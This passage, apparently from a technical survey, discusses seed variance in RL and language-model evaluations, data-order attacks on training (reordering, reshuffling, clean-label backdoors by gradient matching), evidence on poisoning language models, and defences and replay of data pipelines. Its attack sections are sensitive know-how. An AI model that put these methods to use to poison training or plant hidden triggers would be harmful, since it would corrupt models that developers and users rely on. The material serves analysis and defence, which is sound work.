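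The IQM is 68, but the interval computed from all 3,125 possible draws runs from about 27 to 82. The interval is so wide because 26% of draws include the failed run at least twice, and the IQM then doesn't fully exclude the failure.

Even this wide interval is unreliable, because five runs give little information about how often an agent fails. When there are many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately for each task and then combines them. Every task keeps the same number of runs, so a sample's score cannot rise just because it includes more easy games. On Atari 100k, the resulting intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

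### Is high variance avoidable?

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of the variation. They trained DrQ-v2, an actor-critic agent that controls simulated robots from images, with 40 seeds on each of the five tasks where its scores varied most.

On some tasks, most of the variation came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. On the walking task, the average score was 769 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. If four runs in five scored 960 and the fifth scored zero, the average would be 768 and the standard deviation 384, which is close to these figures.

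An agent's starting weights and first random experience did not seem to decide whether its run failed. Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of agents that shared both but no other randomness. With ten pairs per task, the correlation between paired scores was close to zero. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result does not support a simple division into good and bad starts. Starting with image-processing layers from a successful agent also barely reduced the variation between runs.

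In the failed runs on the walking task, the gradients were instead too small to change the policy. The actor's last step uses the function $\tanh$ to squeeze each action into the range from −1 to 1. The gradient of $\tanh$ is about 5,500 times smaller at an input of 5 than at 0. Nearly all runs began with outputs close to −1 or 1, where the gradient is very small. Most moved away from these extremes, but the failed runs did not. They still explored, because the agent adds random noise after the $\tanh$ step, so lack of exploration was not the cause.

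Bjorck and colleagues tested several remedies with ten seeds each:

| Change | Average score | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation on walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Normalize actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Normalize actor only | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Penalize extreme outputs | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Limit how much a layer amplifies its input | 279 | 105 | 128 |
| Raise the learning rate gradually | 384 | 169 | 423 |
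| Cap the gradient's length at 10 | 326 | 197 | 426 |

A low standard deviation is not enough on its own, since an agent that always fails also has one. Limiting amplification reduced the variation but also lowered the average score, whereas normalization reduced the variation and raised the average score. Hussing and colleagues later applied the same normalization to a critic.

A combination of normalization, the penalty and some extra training for the image layers more than halved the average standard deviation across 21 tasks, though two tasks got worse. Bjorck and colleagues then extended the extra training to the whole run and made the critic's targets less pessimistic, which helped on tasks with rare rewards. These changes brought the total reduction to more than threefold and raised the average score. The experiments show that high variance is sometimes avoidable, but they cover only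 one agent and one set of tasks, and other agents may need different remedies. Resets can also reduce variance when they rescue stalled runs.

### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

For DrQ-v2, the final test added little randomness compared with the differences between training runs, but for language models it can add much more. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same finished model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The evaluation seed affects which answers the model gives and is separate from the training seed, which affects the model itself.

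Many papers test reasoning on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the model answers each problem once, the variance of its score follows the earlier formula for independent errors on a test set. The standard deviation is largest, at 9.1 points, when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. It is smaller in practice because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never.

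*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) evaluated nine already trained models with 20 seeds each. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation of 15 points, so that figure may refer to the range between the lowest and highest scores. In the paper's main table, with ten evaluations per model, no standard deviation exceeds 9 points.

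That table compares published models with the model they started from, to test whether reinforcement learning improved them. The original model, a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Three models trained from it, called Open-RS, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Their developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but none of these three averages differs from the original model's by more than the standard error of the difference. DeepScaleR, which also started from the original model, averaged 37.0%, a lead of about three standard errors. The comparison included only one trained model per method, so it cannot show how either method would do with another training seed.

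### More answers per problem

Averaging $k$ answers per problem divides the standard deviation from evaluation by $\sqrt k$. Later measurements roughly agree with this rule. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for eight answers per problem, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) for 32. Each retested finished models with three evaluation seeds:

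| Answers per AIME 2024 problem | Measured standard deviation | Predicted from 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 2.0–2.4 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 0.7–1.2 | 0.8 |

Using more problems also reduces evaluation noise. With eight answers per problem, one model scored between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME 2024, but its average over four competitions stayed between 34.0% and 35.3%. Without such averaging, noise can hide the difference between methods. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), three models average 54.2%, 50.8% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 over four rounds, but each model's score has a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between rounds.

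Sampling more answers to each problem does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of problems. If the 28.7% model answered 30 new problems once each, its score would have a standard deviation of about 8.3 points. Randomness in the answers alone gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 6.7 points from the choice of problems. Two models that take the same test share some of this variation, so it affects the difference between their scores less than it affects each score.

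### How much do training seeds matter?

Most of the recent training experiments use GRPO, the method described earlier that scores each answer against others in its group. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares it with a variant called Cue-GRPO, over three training seeds and with 256 answers per AIME problem. The first two scores are the average share of correct answers, and the last column compares the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts:

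| Training seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO | Lead of Cue-GRPO in problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 3.4 points |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 4.4 points |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 2.3 points |

With so many answers, evaluation noise in the average share is at most about 0.3 points, so most of the variation in GRPO's score probably came from training. Which method scores higher on this measure depends on the seed. Seed 42, used in the main experiment, happened to give the variant its largest lead on both measures. The variant solved more problems at least once with all three seeds, which is better evidence, although one method would lead on all three seeds by chance a quarter of the time.

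Scores on larger tests vary less between runs. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the scores of a model with 7 billion weights across three GRPO runs have a standard deviation of 1.9 points on AIME 2024, 0.8 on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and 0.3 on GSM8K, a large set of school math problems. Three AIME scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 when two are equal and the third differs by one problem. On programming problems, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports variation of about 0.7–1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and at most about 0.5 for models with 32 billion.

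A very small spread across training runs can be luck. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports an average of 64.18 over eight tests, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across three runs. But the standard deviation was 0.27 for the mathematics half of the tests and 0.24 for the general half. If the halves varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The reported average varied less because the two halves happened to move in opposite directions in these three runs. The reported gain of almost 4 points is much larger than either standard deviation of the average, but the researchers did not repeat the baseline.

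Papers can report the two kinds of variation separately, as *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) does. If $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between trained models and $\sigma_E$ the one between single evaluations, the average of $R$ training runs with $k$ answers per problem has variance

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}\right)$$

With $\sigma_T=1$ and $\sigma_E=4.8$, one training run with 64 answers per problem gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Four runs with 16 answers per problem use the same total number of answers and give 0.8 points. Sampling more answers from a single model cannot reduce the standard deviation below 1 point.

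These results are not evidence that language models vary as much between seeds as the control agents did. Language models start from pretrained weights and can already solve some of the problems, so they depend less on lucky exploration. Supervised fine-tuning can also vary more than the usual error bars indicate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a training variance roughly twice the sampling variance, in a test where the seed controlled only the data order and an adapter's starting weights.

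The largest runs are too expensive to repeat often. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses three runs to estimate an error margin of ±0.02 for the performance that training would eventually reach. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Three runs are also likely to miss occasional failures like those on the walking task. If one run in ten failed, all three would succeed 73% of the time.

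## Attacks that change only the order of training data

A random seed sets the order of training data by chance, but an attacker who controls the order can choose a harmful one. Shumailov and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do this way without changing the dataset, the labels or the network's design.

### What the attacker controls

Before a batch reaches the network, its examples pass through a disk, an operating system, often a distributed storage system, and the software that shuffles the examples and loads them in advance. An attacker who compromised any of these parts could deliver genuine examples in a harmful order. In large projects, different organisations may run different parts.

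Shumailov and colleagues consider two attackers. A white-box attacker can compute the target network's loss on any example. A black-box attacker can't see the network and starts with no knowledge of the data, but handles every batch on its way to training. Both can use three kinds of manipulation:

| Attack | What changes | Does every example still appear once per epoch? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch reordering | The sequence of the batches, which keep their contents | Yes |
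| Batch reshuffling | Which examples share a batch | Yes |
| Batch replacement | Which examples appear at all, since some repeat and others go missing | No |

Batch reshuffling here means deliberate regrouping. Despite the name, it is the opposite of random reshuffling.

### Why a sorted order does damage

Sorting the data makes each batch, or each run of neighbouring batches, unrepresentative of the whole dataset, so gradient errors build up instead of cancelling. The attacker decides which batch comes first in every pair, so the order-dependent double sum from the two-batch calculation no longer stays near its average over random orders.

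Suppose 500 examples pull a single weight towards 1 and another 500 pull it towards −1. Training uses batches of ten, and each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to the batch's average target. After an epoch of random batches, the weight is typically about 0.07 from its best value of 0. If an attacker keeps the same batches but runs them from the lowest average to the highest, the weight ends at about 0.5. If the attacker also regroups the examples, so that the first fifty batches pull only towards −1 and the last fifty only towards 1, it ends at 0.99. Regrouping does more harm because a random batch mixes both kinds of example.

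Shumailov and colleagues derive a condition for this with one weight and normally distributed gradients. Let the batch gradients have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the curvature lie between $m$ and $M$. Putting the largest gradients first is certain to increase the expected order-dependent term if

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

If the curvature varies twofold, the spread between batches must be at least 1.8 times the mean. Averaging over random batches of 32 divides the spread between examples by about 5.7, so an attacker who can only reorder such batches needs individual gradients with a spread ten times their mean. The condition does not cover test accuracy. It is derived from an expansion that requires much smaller steps than those used to train the attacked image networks, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its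 size.

A simpler demonstration uses no neural network. When Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy points one at a time, sorted by error, the line's two parameters kept oscillating around the best values. A learning rate ten times higher made the oscillations much larger. When they used batches of four and changed only the order of the batches, the oscillations died down and the fit succeeded.

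### Estimating losses from outside

The attacker needs a way to rank the examples. Finding the most harmful order from gradients and curvatures would take a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues ranked examples by loss instead, reasoning that badly predicted examples usually have large gradients. They accept that this may not hold for every network.

A black-box attacker, who has no access to the target network, can't compute its losses but can train a separate network, called a surrogate, on the same batches. The surrogate can be much weaker than the target. In the experiments, the small network LeNet-5 was the surrogate for ResNet-18. Its losses ranked the examples well enough that black-box reshuffling attacks did about as much damage as those with access to the target.

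### Results on images and text

The tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and a small text classifier on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. The attacker arranged the data by rising loss, by falling loss, or in one of two patterns that alternate between the extremes. The table gives the range of test accuracy over these four orders, for batches of 32:

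| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, with first-epoch batches reused | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordering, with new batches each epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Reshuffling, with first-epoch data reused | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffling, with new data each epoch | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

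The fourth row understates the damage because each score comes from the epoch with the lowest test loss. For image networks under reshuffling with reused data, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only recording the examples. In almost every later epoch, these networks did little better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

### How much of the loss comes from order

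In the best-known result, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 78%. This result depends on the attacker recording the first epoch's batches and replaying them for the rest of training, which also fixes the data augmentation. Normal training crops and rotates each picture differently each time, but the attacked network received the same altered copies for 100 epochs. Repeating the same copies makes memorization easier in any order, and these networks do look overfitted. Their training accuracy was above 99% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100, while their accuracy on new pictures fell.

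When the attacker sorted new batches in every epoch, most of the effect disappeared. Reordering then lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on CIFAR-100 across all batch sizes. Shumailov and colleagues ran each condition once and give a standard deviation of 1–3 points for the image tasks, so even these losses could be mostly noise. On the text data, which had no crops or rotations to freeze, reordering did almost nothing in either version.

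The published comparison lacks a control run that replays the first epoch's batches in random order. If that run also ended near 78%, the loss would come from the frozen data and not from the sorting. The comparison also can't separate the effect of how examples were grouped from the effect of augmentation, because new batches changed both. It does show that the large loss requires more than a bad sequence of otherwise normal batches.

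Reshuffling, in which the attacker decides which examples go into each batch, sharply lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with new data. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with new data kept 57–62% accuracy at a batch size of 32 but only 13–17% at 128, so larger batches don't protect against this attack. On AG News, three of the four orders lowered accuracy by 28–41 points and the fourth by about 2, though these text results varied by up to 15 points between runs.

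Batch normalization, rather than the order-dependent term, may cause some of this damage. ResNets use it to rescale signals, with the current batch's averages during training and stored running averages at test time. Batches full of similar examples would distort the stored averages, and the network could then fail on ordinary pictures even if its weights were sound. Shumailov and colleagues don't test this. It can't be the only mechanism, because the effect also appears in the line-fitting example, which doesn't use batch normalization.

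### A single attacked epoch

To simulate an attacker who has only brief access, Shumailov and colleagues changed the data order only in the tenth epoch of a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 and shuffled the data normally before and after. The most damaging version, in which every batch contained a single class, undid most of the training progress up to that point. When the attack instead sorted whole batches from lowest to highest loss, accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100.

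A persistent effect is plausible, since the experiments with blurred pictures showed that early training can have lasting effects. But a difference of 3 points is at the upper end of the variation that Shumailov and colleagues report between runs, and their error bars show variation between batches, not between repeated runs. The sudden collapse is well supported, but testing the claim that the damage lasts more than 90 epochs requires runs with several random seeds, with and without the attack.

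### Backdoors from unaltered images

A backdoored network behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training images and give them false labels. Shumailov and colleagues instead used only genuine images with correct labels.

Images change a network's weights only through the gradients they produce, and different sets of images can produce similar gradients. The attacker therefore looks for a group of ordinary images whose combined gradient resembles that of a batch altered to include the trigger. Training on the ordinary images then moves the weights in roughly the same direction, even though the network never receives the altered images.

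The test used VGG-16, an image classifier, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test images with a flag-like trigger that the network put in the attacker's chosen class, with standard deviations across target classes:

| Batch size | Altered training images | Genuine images, with model access | Genuine images, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.7% | 91 ± 13% | 56 ± 20% |
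| 64 | 99.6% | 77 ± 17% | 49 ± 23% |
| 128 | 99.7% | 69 ± 21% | 68 ± 19% |

Networks without a backdoor chose that class about 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 78–83%, close to the 80–82% of unattacked networks, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

The usually quoted results, 91% with access to the model and 68% without, come from different batch sizes. Access improved the result by 35 percentage points at a batch size of 32 but made no measurable difference at 128.

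Success also depended heavily on the trigger. A pattern of nine white lines, which affected as much of the image as the flag did, worked only 22–34% of the time with access and 16–18% without it. In a text classifier, a trigger of 50 commas worked 69% of the time with batches of 32 but 5% with batches of 128.

This attack uses clean data but changes more than its order. The attacker repeats some examples and leaves others out, so the attack is a form of batch replacement. No permutation of the dataset could produce the same batches.

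An attacker also cannot imitate every gradient. If all genuine gradients have the form $(x, 2x)$, none of them equals $(1, 1)$, and the nearest, $(0.6, 1.2)$, is about 0.45 away. Shumailov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that genuine gradients vary in every direction. That assumption fails for a network with more weights than training examples because, for example, 50,000 gradients cannot span millions of directions. The attack works when an approximate match is good enough, but the theory gives no way to predict when that is.

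### Later attacks

Follow-up work has mostly moved away from attacks that change only the order. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the same gradient-matching idea to data augmentation. The attacker leaves the order alone and picks the supposedly random settings that alter each picture. These settings can vary continuously, so the attacker can tune them by gradient descent instead of trying random groups of images. On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 128, the trigger worked 95.8% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The paper shares authors and code with the original attack, so it is an extension rather than an independent replication.

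*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) attacks federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and a central server combines their updates. The server does not control the participants' data loaders, so a compromised participant can train mainly on its own high-loss examples, all of them genuine. The server normally discards unusual updates as a defence, but these updates come from real training on real data. The paper reports an accuracy drop of 8.98% against one such defence. Like the backdoor, this attack selects examples as well as ordering them.

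*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the order of the training data. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit stuck at zero for every example stops learning. The researchers had full access to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and they chose up to 100 of the 60,000 training images to go first, aiming to push units into that state. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training.

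Li and colleagues call this effect modest, and it may be smaller than it looks. They trained only one network per condition, and moving 50 images to the front lowered accuracy less (0.26 percentage points) than moving 20 (0.54 points). Accuracy also fell by 0.1 points between two epochs of normal training. Adding 200 artificial images to a randomly shuffled dataset lowered accuracy to about 86–88% in most conditions. That loss is roughly ten times the loss from reordering, so an attacker who can alter the data has little reason to change only the order.

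### Large language models

None of these order-only attacks targeted a large language model. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that varied the position of altered data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs with poisoned examples at different points. When these examples came at the start, they planted a backdoor, but later training on about 100,000 clean examples removed it almost completely. Poisoned examples at the end could also plant a backdoor, though more were needed if the model had first trained on more clean data. This fits the recency effect, and an attacker who controls the order could therefore make the effect of a small amount of altered data persist.

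Whether order alone could seriously harm such a model is an open question. The olympiad-reasoning model described earlier did much worse with one perplexity ordering than with a random order, so a bad order can hurt performance in fine-tuning even when nobody intends harm. The black-box attack as published would be harder to use against single-pass pretraining, because it uses the first epoch to record the data and single-pass training has no second epoch. However, an attacker inside the storage system could avoid this wait by reading ahead.

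### Randomness that others can check

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness in their batches. In the simplest version, the developer fixes the seed before training, and the training process recomputes the permutation and compares each delivered example with the expected one. This would catch all three kinds of manipulation, including the case where the shuffle is sound but the disk delivers examples in a different order.

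The choice of seed also needs protection, because an attacker who picks it can try many seeds and keep the most harmful one. Among a million random shuffles, the most extreme is about five standard deviations from the average on any normally distributed score, which is far less extreme than a sorted order but not negligible. Generating the seed by combining random numbers from several parties prevents an attacker from choosing it. The seed should also stay secret until training ends, because anyone who contributes data and knows the order in advance could arrange for poisoned examples to appear late in training.

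In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found weak practices in how machine-learning libraries generate random numbers, such as taking seeds from a fixed string or the system clock. The possible consequences they list include harmful batches and shifts in accuracy between groups of people. Their tool, RNGGuard, finds the random functions in a library and replaces insecure ones while the program runs, which slows the program moderately. It can also test the quality of the random numbers during training, but this slows the program much more.

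Securing the random number generator, as tools like RNGGuard aim to do, would stop an attacker from tampering with the random numbers. The attacker could still rearrange the examples afterwards, so training also needs a check on the delivered batches.

### Testing the batches themselves

Shumailov and colleagues argue that simple countermeasures are difficult because reordering and reshuffling still use every example exactly once. That defeats a count of examples, which would catch only replacement. It doesn't defeat tests of how the examples are arranged, and their strongest attacks should be easy to spot in principle:

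- **Single-class batches.** With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 32 contains only one class about once in $10^{31}$ batches.
- **Reshuffling by loss.** The average losses of random batches of 32 should vary with 1/32 of the variance of single examples. Sorting the examples first makes this variance about 32 times too large.
- **Reordering by loss.** Every batch looks normal on its own, but neighbouring batches have similar losses. In an epoch of 1,563 random batches, the correlation between neighbours should be within about 0.05 of zero. Sorting by rising or falling loss brings it close to 1.

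The losses for the last two tests have to come from a fixed copy of the network, because the loss falls during normal training anyway.

A careful attacker could evade a test for random order by sorting less strictly or by an unmeasured property, though the attack would then do less damage. The test could miss a backdoor that needs only a handful of unusual batches among thousands of normal ones. It would also raise false alarms, because some developers deliberately train on easy examples first or group texts of similar length to save computation. These are arguments from statistics, and the attack papers don't report how well such tests perform against an attacker who knows about them.

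### Separate control of the loader

The reordering, reshuffling and replacement attacks all rely on one compromised component that both handles the data and chooses which examples come next. Splitting these jobs between two components makes the attacks harder. One component can draw the permutation without access to the examples, while the other fetches the requested examples without controlling their order. The training process can then check each example against a list of digital fingerprints that neither component can change.

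It takes less work to shuffle the data again after the last untrusted component. If the whole dataset fits in the trainer's memory, this removes any order the storage system imposed. Very large datasets allow only a partial shuffle within a buffer, which breaks up sorted batches but leaves slow trends across the epoch. If the trainer also draws new random augmentations after this point in every epoch, an attacker cannot keep them the same from one epoch to the next.

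None of this is possible in federated learning, because each participant runs its own data loader. A developer who pays an outside company to train a model could have a second company repeat the training and then compare the results. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) applies this approach to backdoors. For order attacks, the comparison would help only if the second company drew its batches independently or checked them against the agreed permutation. Repeating the first company's batches exactly would reproduce the attack.

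## Recording and replaying the order of a training run

A training process can check the delivered batches against the agreed order only if someone has recorded that order exactly. Researchers need the same record to repeat a run, or to find out what a model trained on just before a loss spike. If a dataset fits in memory, the code and a seed are usually enough to reproduce the order, because the loader draws one permutation of all the examples. Loaders for larger datasets shuffle in several steps, and each step affects the order.

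### How large pipelines shuffle

Reading single examples from random places on a disk is slow, so large pipelines read long stretches of data and mix them afterwards:

1. **Shards.** Developers split the dataset into large files called shards, and the loader shuffles the list of shards.
2. **Worker processes.** Several processes read different shards in parallel, and the loader interleaves their output.
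3. **Shuffle buffer.** The loader fills a buffer in memory with the first examples to arrive. It then repeatedly passes on a random example from the buffer and puts the next arrival in its place.
4. **Sequence packing.** For language models, the code joins documents end to end and cuts the text into sequences of equal length. As Levanter's *Data Loader Design* explains, one document can span several sequences, and one sequence can contain several documents.

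Shuffling the shards leaves neighbouring examples within each shard together. TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* lists the positions of the first 20 ImageNet pictures after such a shuffle. In one run, all 20 came from two short stretches of the dataset, and in another, from positions 43,790 to 43,810. The shuffle buffer is meant to break up these stretches, but it is often too small to do so.

### What a shuffle buffer leaves in order

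Suppose 50,000 images are stored by class, with 5,000 in each of ten classes, and the loader reads them in order through a shuffle buffer of 1,000. The $k$-th output must come from the first $k+999$ images, because the loader has read no others by then. For $k$ up to 4,001, these all belong to the first class, so with batches of 100, the first 40 batches contain only that class. Away from the ends of the dataset, the buffer moves an image by about 740 places on average, compared with about 16,700 for a uniform shuffle. TensorFlow's *shuffle and repeat* recommends a buffer as large as the dataset for perfect shuffling.

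*Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) compares five shuffling methods on linear models and image networks. When the stored data was already in random order, training without further shuffling worked about as well as a full shuffle. When the data was stored in order of class, shuffling with a buffer that held 10% of it gave higher accuracy than no shuffling but lower than a full shuffle. A full shuffle before training is slow for large datasets, and keeping the original data as well as the shuffled copy doubles the disk space.

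Their remedy, CorgiPile, shuffles at two levels. The loader fills the buffer with random blocks of neighbouring examples, then shuffles them all together. Reading a random block of 10 megabytes or more is about as fast as reading in sequence. If each image takes up 100 kilobytes, a 10-megabyte block holds 100 images and the buffer holds ten blocks. The first 1,000 images the loader outputs then contain six or seven classes on average, instead of one. Blocks of 20 images would nearly always bring in all ten classes but take longer to read.

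Xu and colleagues report that CorgiPile reached about the same accuracy as a full shuffle and trained 1.5 times faster on ImageNet. The theory is less encouraging for data sorted by class. For strongly convex losses, the main term of their error bound is the one for independent draws multiplied by

$$\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)h_D$$

where the buffer holds $n$ of the $N$ blocks. The factor $h_D$ is 1 if every block is a random mixture, and equals the number of examples per block if all the gradients in a block are the same. If gradients in the example depended only on the class, the product would be about 98, and the buffer would need to hold 496 of the 500 blocks to bring it below 1. The case for CorgiPile on such data therefore rests on the experiments. *Corgi^2* (2023) adds a cheap partial shuffle before training, which reads blocks into a buffer, mixes them and writes out new blocks.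 This makes each block more varied, which lowers $h_D$.

### What a replay needs

To reproduce the order later, a developer has to save everything that influenced it:

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | One added or deleted document shifts all the later ones |
| List of shards | A seed permutes positions in the list, so a changed list gives a different order |
| All seeds and the software version | Shards, buffer and data sources can each have their own random number generator |
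| Number of workers, interleaving settings and buffer size | They determine how examples from different shards mix |
| Batch size | It determines which examples share an update |
| Packing rules | Sequence length and separators determine where each sequence begins |
| Position at each restart | The loader has to continue at the exact example where it stopped |
| Skipped batches | Developers sometimes skip data after a loss spike |

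Resuming a run exactly where it stopped requires more than a count of the examples read. If a machine fails after the loader in the image example has read 20,000 images, about 1,000 of them are still in the buffer. Restarting from image 20,001 with an empty buffer would leave those images out of that epoch. Some loaders therefore save their whole state with the model's weights. According to MaxText's *Grain pipeline*, the Grain loader writes its state to a small file in each checkpoint and restores the exact position from it.

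OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, has a training pipeline built for replay. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe separate random number generators for choosing the next data source, ordering each source's shards, and ordering the documents within a shard. A saved state includes the number of documents used from each source, the epoch for each source, the state of the generator that chooses the next source, and any text still waiting to fill a sequence. The seeds for shards and documents depend partly on a hash of the source's name, a number computed from its letters. Python's built-in hash can give a different number each time a program starts, which could break replay, so the developers used a fixed hash function.

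Recording the training order exactly does not make the shuffle uniform. In OPEN-1B, as in any pipeline that shuffles shards and then the documents within each shard, documents from the same shard stay close together in every permutation.

### When the number of machines changes

Large runs divide each batch among many GPUs, and the number of GPUs can change when hardware fails or becomes available. In a simple scheme, each GPU reads its own section of the data. For eight examples, numbered 0 to 7, and batches of four, the batches are:

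| GPUs | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7 |
| 2 | 0 1 4 5 | 2 3 6 7 |
| 4 | 0 2 4 6 | 1 3 5 7 |

The seed and the data are the same in every row, but the network trains on different batches.

Deterministic loaders avoid this by fixing one global order and then dividing it among the GPUs. In OPEN-1B, GPU $r$ out of $R$ takes sequence $m$ if dividing $m$ by $R$ leaves the remainder $r$. Changing $R$ then changes which GPU processes a sequence but not which batch contains it. The batch still has to divide evenly among the GPUs. OPEN-1B's main batches consisted of 288 pieces, which can be split evenly among 48 GPUs (six each) or 32 (nine each), but not 40.

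MosaicML's *Elastic Determinism* describes a loader with the same aim. A run can start on 24 GPUs, continue on 16 and finish on 48 with the same loss curve, as long as the total batch size stays the same. According to MosaicML's *FAQs and Tips*, users must use the library's own data loader instead of the standard PyTorch one for this to work, and must also give the batch size to the dataset object.

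### Errors in seeds and records

The seed in a configuration file may not control the shuffle. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained a model for images and text with three seeds per method. The seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data loader's shuffle, so all three runs of a method went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order. Liu and Wu disclose the error and give a one-line fix that sets every random number generator just before training starts.

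They argue that their standard deviations are a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. This is true of the underlying variance, because the part due to order alone cannot be negative, but an estimate from three runs can be too high or too low. The shared order also affects the averages, because if one method happens to suit that order, running more seeds does not remove its advantage. Saving the identifiers of the first few hundred examples in each run would have revealed the error immediately.

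Records can also go missing after a run. Nishida and colleagues left out one PolyPythias seed because the released data lacked its training indices, which list the examples in order. The omitted model's weights were still available, but researchers could no longer match its checkpoints with its data. Nishida and colleagues used three other seeds for each of two model sizes. At 410 million weights, van der Wal and colleagues had identified one of the three runs as a failure, which left only two normal runs to compare.

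### Why the same order can give different weights

Training on the same examples in the same order may still not reproduce the weights, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different sequence from run to run, and training can amplify the resulting rounding differences.

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues measured how much variation remained after they fixed all the seeds. They trained an image classifier 16 times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the same software and the same model of GPU. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. For pictures of camels, it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. These figures equal 8 and 19 out of 21, so the test may have included very few camels. The researchers also picked out camels as the class with the widest range.

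Some of this variation may have had causes other than rounding. Pham and colleagues point out that parallel data workers can change the order of the examples even when the seed is fixed. The software also timed several versions of each operation at the start of a run and kept the fastest, which could differ between runs. Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed at the time, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware alone could change the results.

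*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same seed differed in loss by up to about 0.02 because of GPU arithmetic, which could also determine whether an unstable run stalled. The batch size and the number of GPUs can also affect the results, even if the examples and their order stay the same. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) notes that changing the batch size can cause the software to use a different version of an operation, with slightly different rounding. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the results, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

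In reinforcement learning, rounding can change the training data, because a tiny difference in probability can make the model write a different word. So a replay needs identical arithmetic both when the model generates answers and when it trains on them.

### The cost of identical arithmetic

Developers can make a run repeatable by adding the terms of each sum in a fixed order, though this slows the run. *DASH* (2026) describes this practice as increasingly standard in industry, partly because it helps developers find the causes of instability. It reports that a widely used deterministic version of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a text, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule made the backward pass, which computes the gradients, up to 1.28 times faster. For generating text, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026)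 cites an initial throughput loss of about 61.5%, which later engineering cut to about 34%. The later system also supports fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

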